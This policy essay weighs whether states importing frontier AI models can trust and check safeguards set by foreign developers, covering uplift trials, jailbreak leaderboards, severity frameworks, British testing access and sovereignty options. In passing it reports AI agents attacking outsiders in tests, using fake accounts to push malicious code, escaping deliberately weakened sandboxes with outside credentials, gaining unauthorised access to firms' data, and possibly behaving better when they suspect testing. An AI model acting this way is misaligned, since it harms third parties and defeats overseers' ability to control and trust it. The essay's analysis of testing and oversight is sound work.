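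With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though again not significantly. The trial makes it unlikely that a mid-2025 model could turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it is much weaker evidence against a moderate effect. It did not test trained scientists.

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology drew a more worrying conclusion from AISI's tests that December, stating in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of reach. Both findings could be true, because a model may help someone complete a single procedure but not a whole series.

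Developers have become more worried as their models have improved. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers who already had substantial resources, but that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and outsiders can't easily repeat its assessments. Still, a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate this danger to its customers, since that invites regulation.

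No published randomized trial has tested 2026 models in a laboratory, with or without safeguards. It is also unclear how long restrictions on biological tools can last. In October, AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it. AISI also tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If agents can do this, vetting a tool's users achieves little.

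In the formula above, the damage from a contagious weapon could be so great that even a tiny increase in the chance of success would matter. This justifies more caution than the trial alone would support, but not unlimited caution, because the same reasoning could be used to rule out almost any help with biology, including help for vaccine makers whose work also protects people in other countries.

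### Surveillance

A government that uses a model to watch people mostly harms its own residents, as Poland's did with the spyware Pegasus, but it can also target exiles and foreign critics. In 2018, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found Pegasus on the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident living in Canada, and linked the infection to Saudi Arabia. Canada had not approved this use and could not have stopped it by regulating its own market.

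People have sought help with surveillance from frontier models as well as from spyware like Pegasus. In February 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts, probably Chinese, whose users had worked on a tool for monitoring social media. The users claimed the tool would send Chinese authorities reports on protests in Western countries, but OpenAI could not verify this. They had used ChatGPT for its code and sales material, but the tool itself appeared to run on one of Meta's open-weight models. This is evidence of intent to spy across borders, but nobody has measured how many more people such a tool lets an agency watch.

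States that export AI models can also endanger people in other countries by weakening safeguards for their own agencies. OpenAI's and Anthropic's Pentagon terms protect Americans more clearly than foreigners, so Brazil, for example, could fairly say that a looser rule for American intelligence agencies concerns Brazilians.

### Political and cultural content

States have their strongest claim to set safeguards alone when it comes to political and cultural content. Thailand punishes insults to its king, so a chatbot there might refuse a joke about him that it would tell in Sweden. People in Thailand may have good grounds to object, but the refusal doesn't affect Swedes unless the developer applies the Thai rule to them too.

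Content aimed at another country is different, because a government could use a persuasive model to influence a neighbour's election. AISI's study of political persuasion by chatbots, published in *Science* in December 2025, showed that training and instructions can make a model considerably more persuasive, often at the expense of accuracy. The evidence that such influence works outside experiments is much weaker. In May 2024, OpenAI reported disrupting five covert influence campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and did not think its services had meaningfully increased the campaigns' audiences. Models have improved since then, so that finding may no longer hold.

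### What would settle the question

For cyberattacks, AISI or a similar body could run each attack with a closed model with its safeguards on, the same model with them off, the best open-weight model, and a skilled human alone. The simulated network would need human defenders who respond as they would at work. Other countries would have little reason to object to an importing state's exemption if the closed model without safeguards did little better than the open-weight one, but good reason to insist on conditions if it did much better. AISI already plans to start future runs of Zero Energy from both outside and inside the network, which will at least help measure breaking in separately from moving around inside. Developers could also publish how often they block vetted defenders, to show how much the safeguards hinder defence.

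Attacks that nobody ordered have to be measured differently, by how often agents go beyond their permitted scope in ordinary work and how often the barriers around them hold. Compulsory incident reports of the kind Australia is considering would help, especially if companies also reported how many runs they had checked.

A convincing biology trial would need to be much larger than the one in 2025. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in success from 5% to 10%, researchers would need more than 400 people in each group. They could use harmless organisms and compare groups using a 2026 model without safeguards, an open-weight model, or the internet alone. They would also need to include people with some training, since Anthropic is concerned about capable groups. Even a clear result would apply only to models of about the same strength.

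Evidence is less decisive for surveillance. Developers could report how many of the misuse cases they find involve targets in another country, and tests could measure how much faster analysts work with a model. But even without such evidence, Canada can object to a foreign government reading the messages of someone living in Canada.

Researchers could measure whether political campaigns aimed abroad change what people believe or how they vote. If the effect were large, neighbouring countries would have grounds to demand limits on those campaigns, but not on what a Thai chatbot tells Thais about their king.

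## Whether an importing state can check safeguards set abroad

Relying on foreign safeguards is less risky for a country that can test them. If a health ministry can check whether Fable 5.2's biology classifier blocks dangerous requests and lets ordinary ones through, it has less reason to insist on setting the classifier itself.

### What a check requires

Testers need the model before release, so the developer can fix faults before anyone exploits them. They also need a version with the classifiers switched off. If a classifier blocks a tester's request for a working exploit from Fable 5.2, the tester still doesn't know whether the model could have written it, or how much damage a jailbreak might do. Anthropic also switches safeguards off to measure ability. In one of its tests, according to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 publicly known software flaws, and Opus 5.5,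 running without its safeguards, found 81.3%. Whoever receives such a version has to contain it, as AISI learned in July when agents in its tests attacked outsiders.

To measure the safeguards, testers need the version that customers will use, with the same classifiers and instructions, but they don't always get it. The blogger thezvi points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one. That version is acceptable for a cautious estimate of what the model can do, but testers can learn little from it about the final safeguards.

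A tester also needs to make enough attempts. Anthropic says its June classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. If the true rate were only 99%, a tester who made 100 attempts would still see all of them blocked about 37% of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37). The tester would need to see about 300 attempts blocked in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is at least 99%, and the result would cover only that technique.

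Such results go out of date when the developer changes the safeguards, so testers need notice of each change. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. An agency that had tested Fable 5.1 would have to repeat its tests to learn whether its own users had benefited and whether more dangerous requests now got through. It would need to run roughly 2,300 harmless requests on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the false-positive rate from 2% to 1%.

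Checking safeguards takes staff who can find attacks that the developer missed. In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). AISI also developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. A health ministry with two software engineers probably couldn't do that.

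Only the US government has a public promise from Anthropic that covers most of these requirements, including company staff to work alongside its testers.

### What an ordinary customer can learn

A government without special access can still test the public version, and it is well placed to measure false positives. Fable notifies users when it blocks a request, so a hospital can count how often it blocks staff working in their own language. In 2025, a group of national AI safety institutes led by Singapore's ran more than 6,000 translated prompts on two open-weight models in ten languages and found that the strength of the safeguards varied between languages.

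Outsiders can also find weak safeguards. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, ran 1,500 attacks built from publicly documented techniques against each of four models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biology. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives the results:

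| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

This would help a ministry choose between the four. Developers' own reports are less useful because they have usually compared each model with its predecessor, as FAR.AI notes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. But FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum. A model that passes has withstood known techniques, but a skilled attacker may invent a new one.

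Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an American start-up, had 78 model reports by late November. It lists the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons would succeed as 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Even at the lower rate, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have about an even chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan found these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

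A ministry that sends a list of dangerous questions and counts the refusals could easily be misled. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic argued in a November paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops. An ordinary customer also can't measure what the model could do without its classifiers, and may not notice a change the developer doesn't disclose.

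Customers who find a gap may have nowhere to report it. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that most developers exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Anthropic accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 from anyone and lets researchers publish them once they and the company agree on the timing. But it has no equally open channel for biological or chemical jailbreaks.

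### How Britain lost and regained access

The AI Security Institute (AISI) comes closest to meeting all the requirements from abroad. Britain set it up in 2023, and Bloomberg calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). But developers give it their models voluntarily, and it missed one in September.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
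|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI | On the record, from Anthropic and AISI's director |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra, which AISI has tested | On the record, from AISI's director |
| 24 September | News breaks that the White House has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies test new models first | Politico, citing unnamed sources; a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg |
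| 11 October | News breaks that the White House has dropped the request | *The Telegraph* |
| 12 October | Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, says AISI will have access before release | On the record, in a speech |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, whose underlying model AISI has tested | Help Net Security |

Politico reported that the request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior administration official defended it, telling Politico that US review came first "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company confirmed the request.

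It is less certain that the request explains the loss of Mythos 5.1. LBC says it does, but Politico said only that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the request so far. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, didn't blame Washington when he wrote to a parliamentary committee. He said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He also pointed to GPT-6 Astra and wrote that AISI's relationships let it test "a range of models", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

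If the official described the policy correctly, US agencies may have finished with Astra early enough for AISI to test it before release. A rule that Americans go first can still leave the British time to test, but how much depends on how long the Americans take.

The administration wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. That makes some sense for a model that finds unknown flaws, since each extra user is another possible leak. But British hospitals run much of the same software as American ones, so they are exposed to the same flaws while they wait. AISI could presumably have tested Fable 5.1 after its launch, like any other customer. It would have learned something about the public safeguards, but not what the model could do without them.

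*The Telegraph* credited the reversal to Narayan's lobbying. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. AISI now tests new American models before release again, with the developers' consent and without an American objection. Neither government is known to have published terms guaranteeing this. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

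AISI therefore needs permission from the developer and, in practice, from Washington. Its money and skill make it useful to both, which probably helped it regain access within six weeks. A smaller institute would have less to offer.

### Other countries' testers

Few other importing states have a comparable institute, and legal power doesn't necessarily come with practical access.

| Body | Power to demand a model for testing | Known access to closed frontier models | Published results |
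|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Britain | None | Before release, by consent | Extensive |
| AI Office, European Union | Yes, under the AI Act | No evaluation publicly known | None from an evaluation under the Act |
| AI Safety Institute, Australia | None | No pre-release test widely reported | No frontier-model test widely reported |
| AI Safety Institute, Singapore | None | No pre-release test widely reported | Joint tests, including the one in ten languages |
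| CERT-In, India | None known | A Mythos model, as a user | None known from its trials |

Australia announced its AI safety institute in November 2025 and planned to open it early the next year. The institute advises the government and existing regulators, but it can't make a developer hand over a model. Testing powers would go to the separate regulator that the government has promised.

India's CERT-In has a stronger model than most foreign agencies have, but it uses the model to look for software flaws rather than to test the safeguards. CERT-In has also disclosed that AI agents gained unauthorised access to sensitive data held by Indian firms. The Indian Express reported that the agents belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI. A state can investigate breaches of its own networks without a developer's permission, but only after they have happened.

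Open-weight models are much easier to check than Mythos 5.2, which nobody can download and test unless Anthropic agrees. In September 2025 CAISI, the US testing body, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI ran them from downloaded weights, so it didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American AI abroad, so it had an interest in the result, but anyone with the hardware could download the same weights and repeat the test.

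### How serious is a jailbreak?

Parties can still disagree after a good test, as Anthropic and the US government did in June, when they had no common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Foreign governments were in a worse position because Anthropic had switched the model off, so their agencies could not try the jailbreak on it as customers.

On 30 June, Anthropic announced that it was drafting a common measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. The draft that Anthropic released in July scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

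- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. Reviewers may raise it, for instance if the developer can't fix the gap soon, but may not lower it.

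Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before its disclosure would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would be rated level 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

This rule would probably have favoured Anthropic in June, because its tests with weaker models imply a capability gain of zero. The government could reply that Amazon's examples did not show everything the technique could unlock. To settle that, a tester would need the exact technique, a working copy of Fable 5 and the strongest alternative models. Under the framework, the two sides would have known what to measure, but they might still have disagreed about the result.

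Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor, but observed that the company was trying to write rules for the whole industry. A developer has an interest in a scale that gives its own incidents low scores. Publishing the criteria lets others challenge a score, but Anthropic's draft names no independent body to rule on such challenges.

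The CNAS proposal, published four days before Anthropic's announcement, would have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other developers' models and rate its severity. Its severity scale has four parts, as Anthropic's does, but one part, which Anthropic's lacks, is whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also over a long task. This would make American decisions more predictable, but American agencies would still do the scoring.

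In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of its own framework for grading jailbreaks. Its four criteria closely resemble Anthropic's, though Tom's Hardware could not confirm in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that Anthropic had helped to write it. Each criterion gets a score from 0 to 3, and the total gives a rating from low to critical. The score for capability gain limits how high or low the rating can go. The top score for capability gain means the jailbroken model performs about as well in cyberattacks as a version without safeguards, which is hard to establish unless the tester has that version.

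The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. It plans to test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks, according to Kumari in *Explained*. No government is known to have adopted the framework.

Even a settled scale would leave the response open, because it measures the danger from an attacker and takes no account of false positives.

Testers can also agree on what a model did and disagree about why. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model in the tests that led to attacks on outsiders in July. They disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have detected that they were being tested, in which case their good behaviour might not last outside the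 test.

Anthropic's November results have the same problem. It put models in a sandbox (a closed test environment) that it had deliberately weakened, and gave them tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

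### What would show that outside checking works

Developers could measure how well testers detect weakened safeguards. Suppose Anthropic gave AISI 20 copies of a model after secretly weakening the classifiers in ten. If AISI identified nine of the ten and wrongly suspected only one of the others, importing states would have good reason to trust its reports. If it found only three, a report of no problems would be weak evidence that the safeguards worked. A second institute could repeat the test without seeing AISI's answers, which would show whether the result depended on one unusually good team.

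An institute could also show what developers do with its findings by publishing, after a safe delay, which faults it reported before release, which ones the developer fixed, and whether the fixes survived another test. If the developer fixed serious faults or delayed the launch, the check had some effect. Over several years, researchers could compare the test results with later incidents. If models that did badly in tests don't cause more trouble in use, the tests are measuring the wrong thing.

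A foreign tester also has to be able to publish bad news without losing access to the next model. By late October, AISI had reported the attacks by Mythos 5, and Anthropic still included AISI among the testers of Mythos 5.2. That is mildly encouraging, although AISI may have received the new model before its report came out, and its own set-up partly caused the attacks. The evidence would be stronger if AISI published a report that made a developer postpone a profitable launch and still received that developer's next model on time.

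## What dependence costs in sovereignty, and what the alternatives cost

Even Britain's AISI, the best-placed foreign tester, depends on permission that the developer or the US government could withdraw. Governments often call such dependence a loss of sovereignty, but they use "sovereignty" to mean at least three things, and a country can lose one while keeping the others.

### Three meanings of sovereignty

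Legal authority is the right to decide. Denmark's parliament can legislate on what a benefits chatbot may tell claimants, and no foreign parliament can do so for Denmark. Effective control is the power to carry a decision out. If the chatbot runs on an American model whose safeguards block discussion of disability payments, Denmark has legal authority over the chatbot but can't make it answer questions about them. Security from arbitrary interference means no outsider can overturn the decision at will. Even if the chatbot worked perfectly, Denmark would lack this security if the developer could change the model overnight without giving a reason or hearing an objection.

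Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a June 2026 workshop, suggests thinking of AI sovereignty as "AI agency", a country's ability to carry out choices that serve its national interests. This definition covers authority and control, but barely addresses control that lasts only as long as a supplier cooperates.

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power over them, even if that power is never used. The traditional example is a slave who does as he likes only because his kind master allows it. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit (2016) extends this idea to whole peoples, arguing that no other state, international agency or multinational corporation should dominate them. By this standard, a ministry whose American model has never failed is still in a weak position if the developer or the US government can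 withdraw the model at will. The ministry may also become cautious, and its government might soften a tax on American technology companies before anyone in Washington has complained.

Pettit also wants states not to dominate their own people. A government that takes control of its safeguards is no longer subject to a foreign developer's power, but its police may no longer be bound by the developer's red-line principles.

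In *Weaponised interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how some states gain power over others from economic networks in which most traffic passes through a few hubs. A state with jurisdiction over a hub can read what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect), provided its domestic laws and institutions let it give the necessary orders. The United States and its allies together could do both with SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. On the internet, the United States could collect information from American companies but had no institutions for making them cut other countries off.

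American AI developers increasingly look like hubs that foreign governments depend on. If a developer keeps records of foreign officials' requests, the US government might demand them. The June directive used the chokepoint effect, in which a government restricts others' access to a hub.

SWIFT's history also shows that an alternative to one supplier can become a chokepoint itself once it is widely used. European banks and American competitors of a large New York bank founded SWIFT in the 1970s, partly because they feared depending on that bank's own messaging system. They put its headquarters near Brussels. By 2016, about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it.

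### Dependence by consent

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose work Farrell and Newman criticise, argue that global networks have several hubs and make countries depend on each other. A state that cuts off its customers also hurts itself, and gaps in the network tend to fill over time. American developers do need foreign revenue, and China offers a second source of models.

Farrell and Newman reply that the networks they studied became more centralised, but they exempt commodities that have many suppliers and need no shared network. Some uses of AI may qualify for this exemption. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* points out that people can't easily leave Facebook because their friends are there, whereas a company can switch language models by changing a configuration. This describes a ministry that uses AI to summarise letters well, but it fits a cyber agency less well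 if only two or three American companies offer a strong enough model and each must approve the agency first.

States also accept many dependencies because they gain from them. Ecuador adopted the US dollar in 2000, during an economic crisis, and has no vote on American interest rates. Its inflation fell to single digits within a few years. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania rely on allied fighter jets to patrol their airspace. These countries used their legal authority to give up some control, and self-sufficiency would probably have left them worse off. A government that signs a contract for Fable 5.2 can make the same argument.

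This is a good reply to anyone who treats all dependence as a loss, but it is less persuasive when the supplier can change the terms after the customer has agreed, or when leaving has become too expensive. Ecuador knew who would set its interest rates, and the Federal Reserve publishes its decisions. By contrast, Anthropic kept revising Fable 5's safeguards after customers had adopted it. A government's consent means more when it knows how much notice it will get of changes and how long it would need to switch.

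### A cyber agency and its supplier

Suppose the small democracy described earlier gets what it wanted, and forty analysts at its cyber agency use Mythos 5.2 to decide which flaws in the country's waterworks are urgent. The agency retires its older tools and trains its staff to work with the model.

One Friday, the US government orders Anthropic to stop serving foreigners. The agency keeps its legal authority over the waterworks but loses much of its effective control, because its analysts can't do the work until they find another tool. It also learns how insecure its access was. CEPA notes that customers got no transition period in June. If Washington had published its grounds, given two weeks' notice and heard an appeal, the agency would still have lost the tool but would have had less reason to call the decision arbitrary.

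Suppose access continues, but Anthropic tightens the classifier without telling anyone. The analysts ask for 200 test exploits a week, of which the old classifier blocked four and the new one blocks 60. If the model reports each block, the agency will notice within days. If it gives weaker answers without saying so, the analysts may conclude that dozens of flaws are harmless and postpone the repairs. Anthropic used both methods when it launched Fable 5.

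The agency has again lost some effective control, this time perhaps without knowing it. It has also suffered arbitrary interference, because it had no notice and no way to object. It keeps its legal authority, but the developer's view of acceptable risk has partly replaced the state's decision about how fast to repair its pumps. The threat can therefore come from a company as well as a government. In June, *Open platforms beat power plays*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, observed that both Anthropic and the US government had shown within two weeks that they could restrict what others do with frontier models.

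Finally, suppose that Anthropic, with Washington's approval, gives the neighbouring country a looser access tier. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts such a system, in which countries receive different versions of the same American model. The agency keeps its authority and its control over its own systems, and its analysts can do everything they could before. But the neighbour can now look for flaws in the same pumps with a stronger tool. That may help if the neighbour is friendly and shares what it finds, but if it breaks into the waterworks, it also violates the agency's legal authority.

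The neighbour may have met published security criteria that the agency failed, in which case the unequal access isn't arbitrary. But if the neighbour got the looser tier for buying American aircraft, the agency's government would learn that its own access depended on pleasing Washington in unrelated matters.

A home-built model would protect the agency from a withdrawal and from surprise changes to the classifier, but it wouldn't stop an American developer from giving the neighbour a stronger tool.

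### What the alternatives offer

A government that wants to be less dependent has four main options, which it can combine. The gaps in the table are rough estimates and will change quickly.

| Option | Control of safeguards | Capability gap | Main cost | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Full, but the state must build them | About four to seven months on cyber tasks, July 2026 | Hardware, specialists and safeguards | Foreign labs for new versions; foreign chips |
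| Domestic or regional developer | Full with the weights; otherwise through local law | No reliable figure in months for Mistral | Billions of euros to compete at the frontier | Foreign chips, and another country's law if the developer is abroad |
| Local data centre | None over a closed model's refusals and classifiers; full over an open-weight model | Depends on the model it runs | Construction, power and long waits for the grid | Chips, and the developer of any closed model |
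| Several suppliers | A choice between safeguards that others set | None while a frontier supplier remains available | Repeated testing and approval | The suppliers' home governments |

### Running an open-weight model

An agency that runs its own copy of an open-weight model controls the safeguards and needn't fear being cut off, but it gives up some capability. In June, Barczentewicz guessed in *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* that the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 was four or five months behind Claude Opus 4.8 and five or six behind Mythos and Fable. His evidence included a coding benchmark, DeepSWE, on which GLM 5.2 scored between Claude models from February and April. This is one person's judgement, but it is close to AISI's July figure for cyber tasks.

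A few months can matter a great deal for some tasks. GPT-6 Astra, released about ten weeks after GPT-5.6, can carry out the attack in AISI's hardest simulation, which GPT-5.6 never managed. An agency that must find out whether such an attack could work on its own network may need the newer model, but a ministry that drafts letters or sorts known vulnerabilities probably doesn't. Stanford FSI distinguishes uses that need frontier AI from those for which "good enough" AI will do, and says many countries haven't worked out which of their uses fall into each group.

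Running a model costs money even if the download is free. A model with one trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so the agency needs several expensive AI chips to hold it, and more chips to serve more users. The Daily Star's *Anthropic becomes a cautionary sovereign-AI fable* cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that local AI offerings can cost 10 to 30% more than the alternatives.

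The state also takes over the safety work that the developer would otherwise do. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, warns that Chinese open-weight models come with weaker guardrails. A responsible agency would have to:

- define which requests are harmful, and train a classifier that works in the country's own languages;
- monitor accounts and investigate suspicious use;
- give staff a way to challenge false positives;
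- test new jailbreaks and repair the gaps they expose;
- keep agents away from systems they have no permission to touch.

The agency has to keep doing this for as long as it runs the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they train it further, and that standard tests often miss the damage. Suppose a justice ministry trains a model on its court files to improve its legal vocabulary. The model gets better at law but also becomes more willing to explain how to make a nerve agent. The ministry has to repeat its safety tests after each round of training, even when the training had nothing to do with safety.

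Anthropic can spread the cost of a classifier over millions of users, while a small state would pay for its own. Several states could cut the cost by sharing a classifier, and could still set their own thresholds without giving one foreign company control over all their thresholds.

### Releases can stop

Nobody can recall weights that a state has already downloaded, but developers can stop publishing new ones. If an agency's model is five months behind closed models when releases stop, and closed models keep improving at the same pace, the agency's model will be 17 months behind a year later. The old copy will still work, but attackers may have better tools by then.

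Many national AI projects depend on open-weight models released by others. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) analysed 50 government-backed language-model projects outside the United States and China, using data up to January. Of the 40 that disclosed how they were building their models, 23 used someone else's open weights at least in part. Of the 36 base models they named, 14 were Meta's Llama models, seven were Mistral's and five were Alibaba's Qwen models. Countries with projects built on Llama include Saudi Arabia, Indonesia and Chile.

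Meta has since said that another of its models, Muse Spark, is unsuitable for open release in its current form. Before Meta added protections, the model's chemical and biological abilities crossed the company's high-risk threshold. Alibaba has also signalled a more closed approach. Governments could restrict supply too. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* describes an American debate over whether developers should be allowed to publish the weights of their most advanced models. China's draft export controls would require licences for some large models.

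A ban on American releases would leave importing states more dependent on China. Chinese models already accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year, according to Just Security. CEPS notes that Hugging Face is based in the United States, so an agency that relies on an open-weight model should keep its own copy and the software needed to run it.

### Mistral and other developers outside the United States and China

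A domestic developer can keep publishing new models when foreign developers stop. The French company Mistral is the best-known candidate. On 6 October 2026 it launched Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, trained in its own European data centres. IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026) says that users may download, modify and run it themselves, but need a commercial licence to sell access. Mistral aims the model partly at security teams whose requests closed models often refuse, but attackers can use an open model for the same work.

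Mistral's capability gap is hard to measure in months. IO+ reports that Large 4 solves 93% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and calls this a record for an open model. According to CEPS, AI agents had already reached 96% by June, excluding Mythos. The scores are close, but when several models nearly complete a test, their scores can't show how they would compare on a harder one. IO+ also lists some benchmarks on which Large 4 beats GPT-6 Astra, but those cover tasks such as legal and financial work and locating objects in images.

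Customers have given Mistral mixed reviews. The German search engine Ecosia stopped using Mistral's models because they didn't meet its needs. According to DCNews' *CEO-ul unei companii AI avertizează*, Ecosia's chief executive said that switching to Chinese models halved its costs and improved performance overall. Ecosia is one company with its own requirements, but its switch shows that being European isn't enough to keep a European customer.

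Developing a frontier model costs far more than running someone else's. Mistral raised €3 billion in a funding round led by South Korea's Samsung, according to Newstream's *Evropa může skončit jako digitální kolonie USA a Číny, varuje šéf Mistralu*. The Economist wrote in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each raised well over $100 billion. Governments could help local developers by buying from them. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* proposes steering part of the EU's roughly €2 trillion in annual public procurement towards European open-weight developers, which would avoid direct subsidies. Taxpayers would still get less for their money if the chosen model were worse or more expensive than a foreign one.

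France has more legal authority over Mistral than other countries do. A Polish agency that uses Mistral's hosted service still imports it from France, although EU law applies in both countries and the agency can download some of the models. Other governments are training their own models. Chavez lists Switzerland's Apertus, Spain's ALIA and the EU-backed OpenEuroLLM, among others, and says Japan, India, Germany and South Korea have projects aimed at the frontier. A less ambitious national model could still handle public services in a local language well, and its owners would set the safeguards.

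None of these developers is fully independent. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 American-designed Nvidia chips. The Daily Star points out that leading models also depend on the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. If Washington restricted chip sales, a European developer could keep running its existing model but might struggle to train the next one.

### Data centres at home

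A domestic data centre keeps sensitive data in the country and provides computing power that a foreign cloud company can't divert elsewhere. But the developer still controls any closed model running there, so for safeguards the data centre is mainly useful for running an open-weight model if the closed one becomes unavailable.

A model needs preparation to work as a fallback. Before any cut-off, the state must obtain the weights, test the safeguards and decide which services get computing power first. Otherwise its officials may spend the first weeks of the cut-off doing this work.

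The Economist cites research by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, which found that a nine-month delay hurts a data centre's finances nearly as much as doubling its lifetime electricity bill. The average wait for a grid connection is two years in the United States, three in India and Britain, and three and a half in Germany and South Korea. The Economist therefore recommends faster permits and grid connections. It sees no need for subsidies, because AI companies will pay for computing power themselves.

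But those companies may use the new capacity for their own customers. A government that wants a fallback should reserve some capacity by contract, or own part of the data centre. It also has to secure replacement chips and keep enough engineers to run the system once the foreign supplier's staff have gone.

### Contracts with several suppliers

An agency with accounts at both Anthropic and OpenAI can take a request that one company blocks and send it to the other. This may get around a false positive, but the agency still doesn't set either company's safeguards, and both may block the same work.

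Thoughtworks' *Model sovereignty is not about owning the model* reports that 78% of companies already use at least two model families. The share using three or more rose from 36% to 59% between July and October 2025. EU rules will end switching fees for data-processing services, including cloud services, from January 2027. Thoughtworks is a technology consultancy with an interest in helping companies use several models, but its advice to own the tests and the software that chooses between models is sensible. An agency that keeps its own tests can check a replacement model in days instead of having to design new tests after it loses access.

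A cyber agency that wants to be able to switch between Anthropic and OpenAI must be vetted by both, because Anthropic's approval for a restricted tier doesn't count at OpenAI. It must also train its analysts on both models and check each model's safeguards whenever they change.

Two suppliers can also fail together. Suppose each has a 10% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 1%. If eight of those ten percentage points come from the risk of a government order covering both companies, the chance rises to about 8%. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) gives a real example from June, when Washington held back both companies' newest models.

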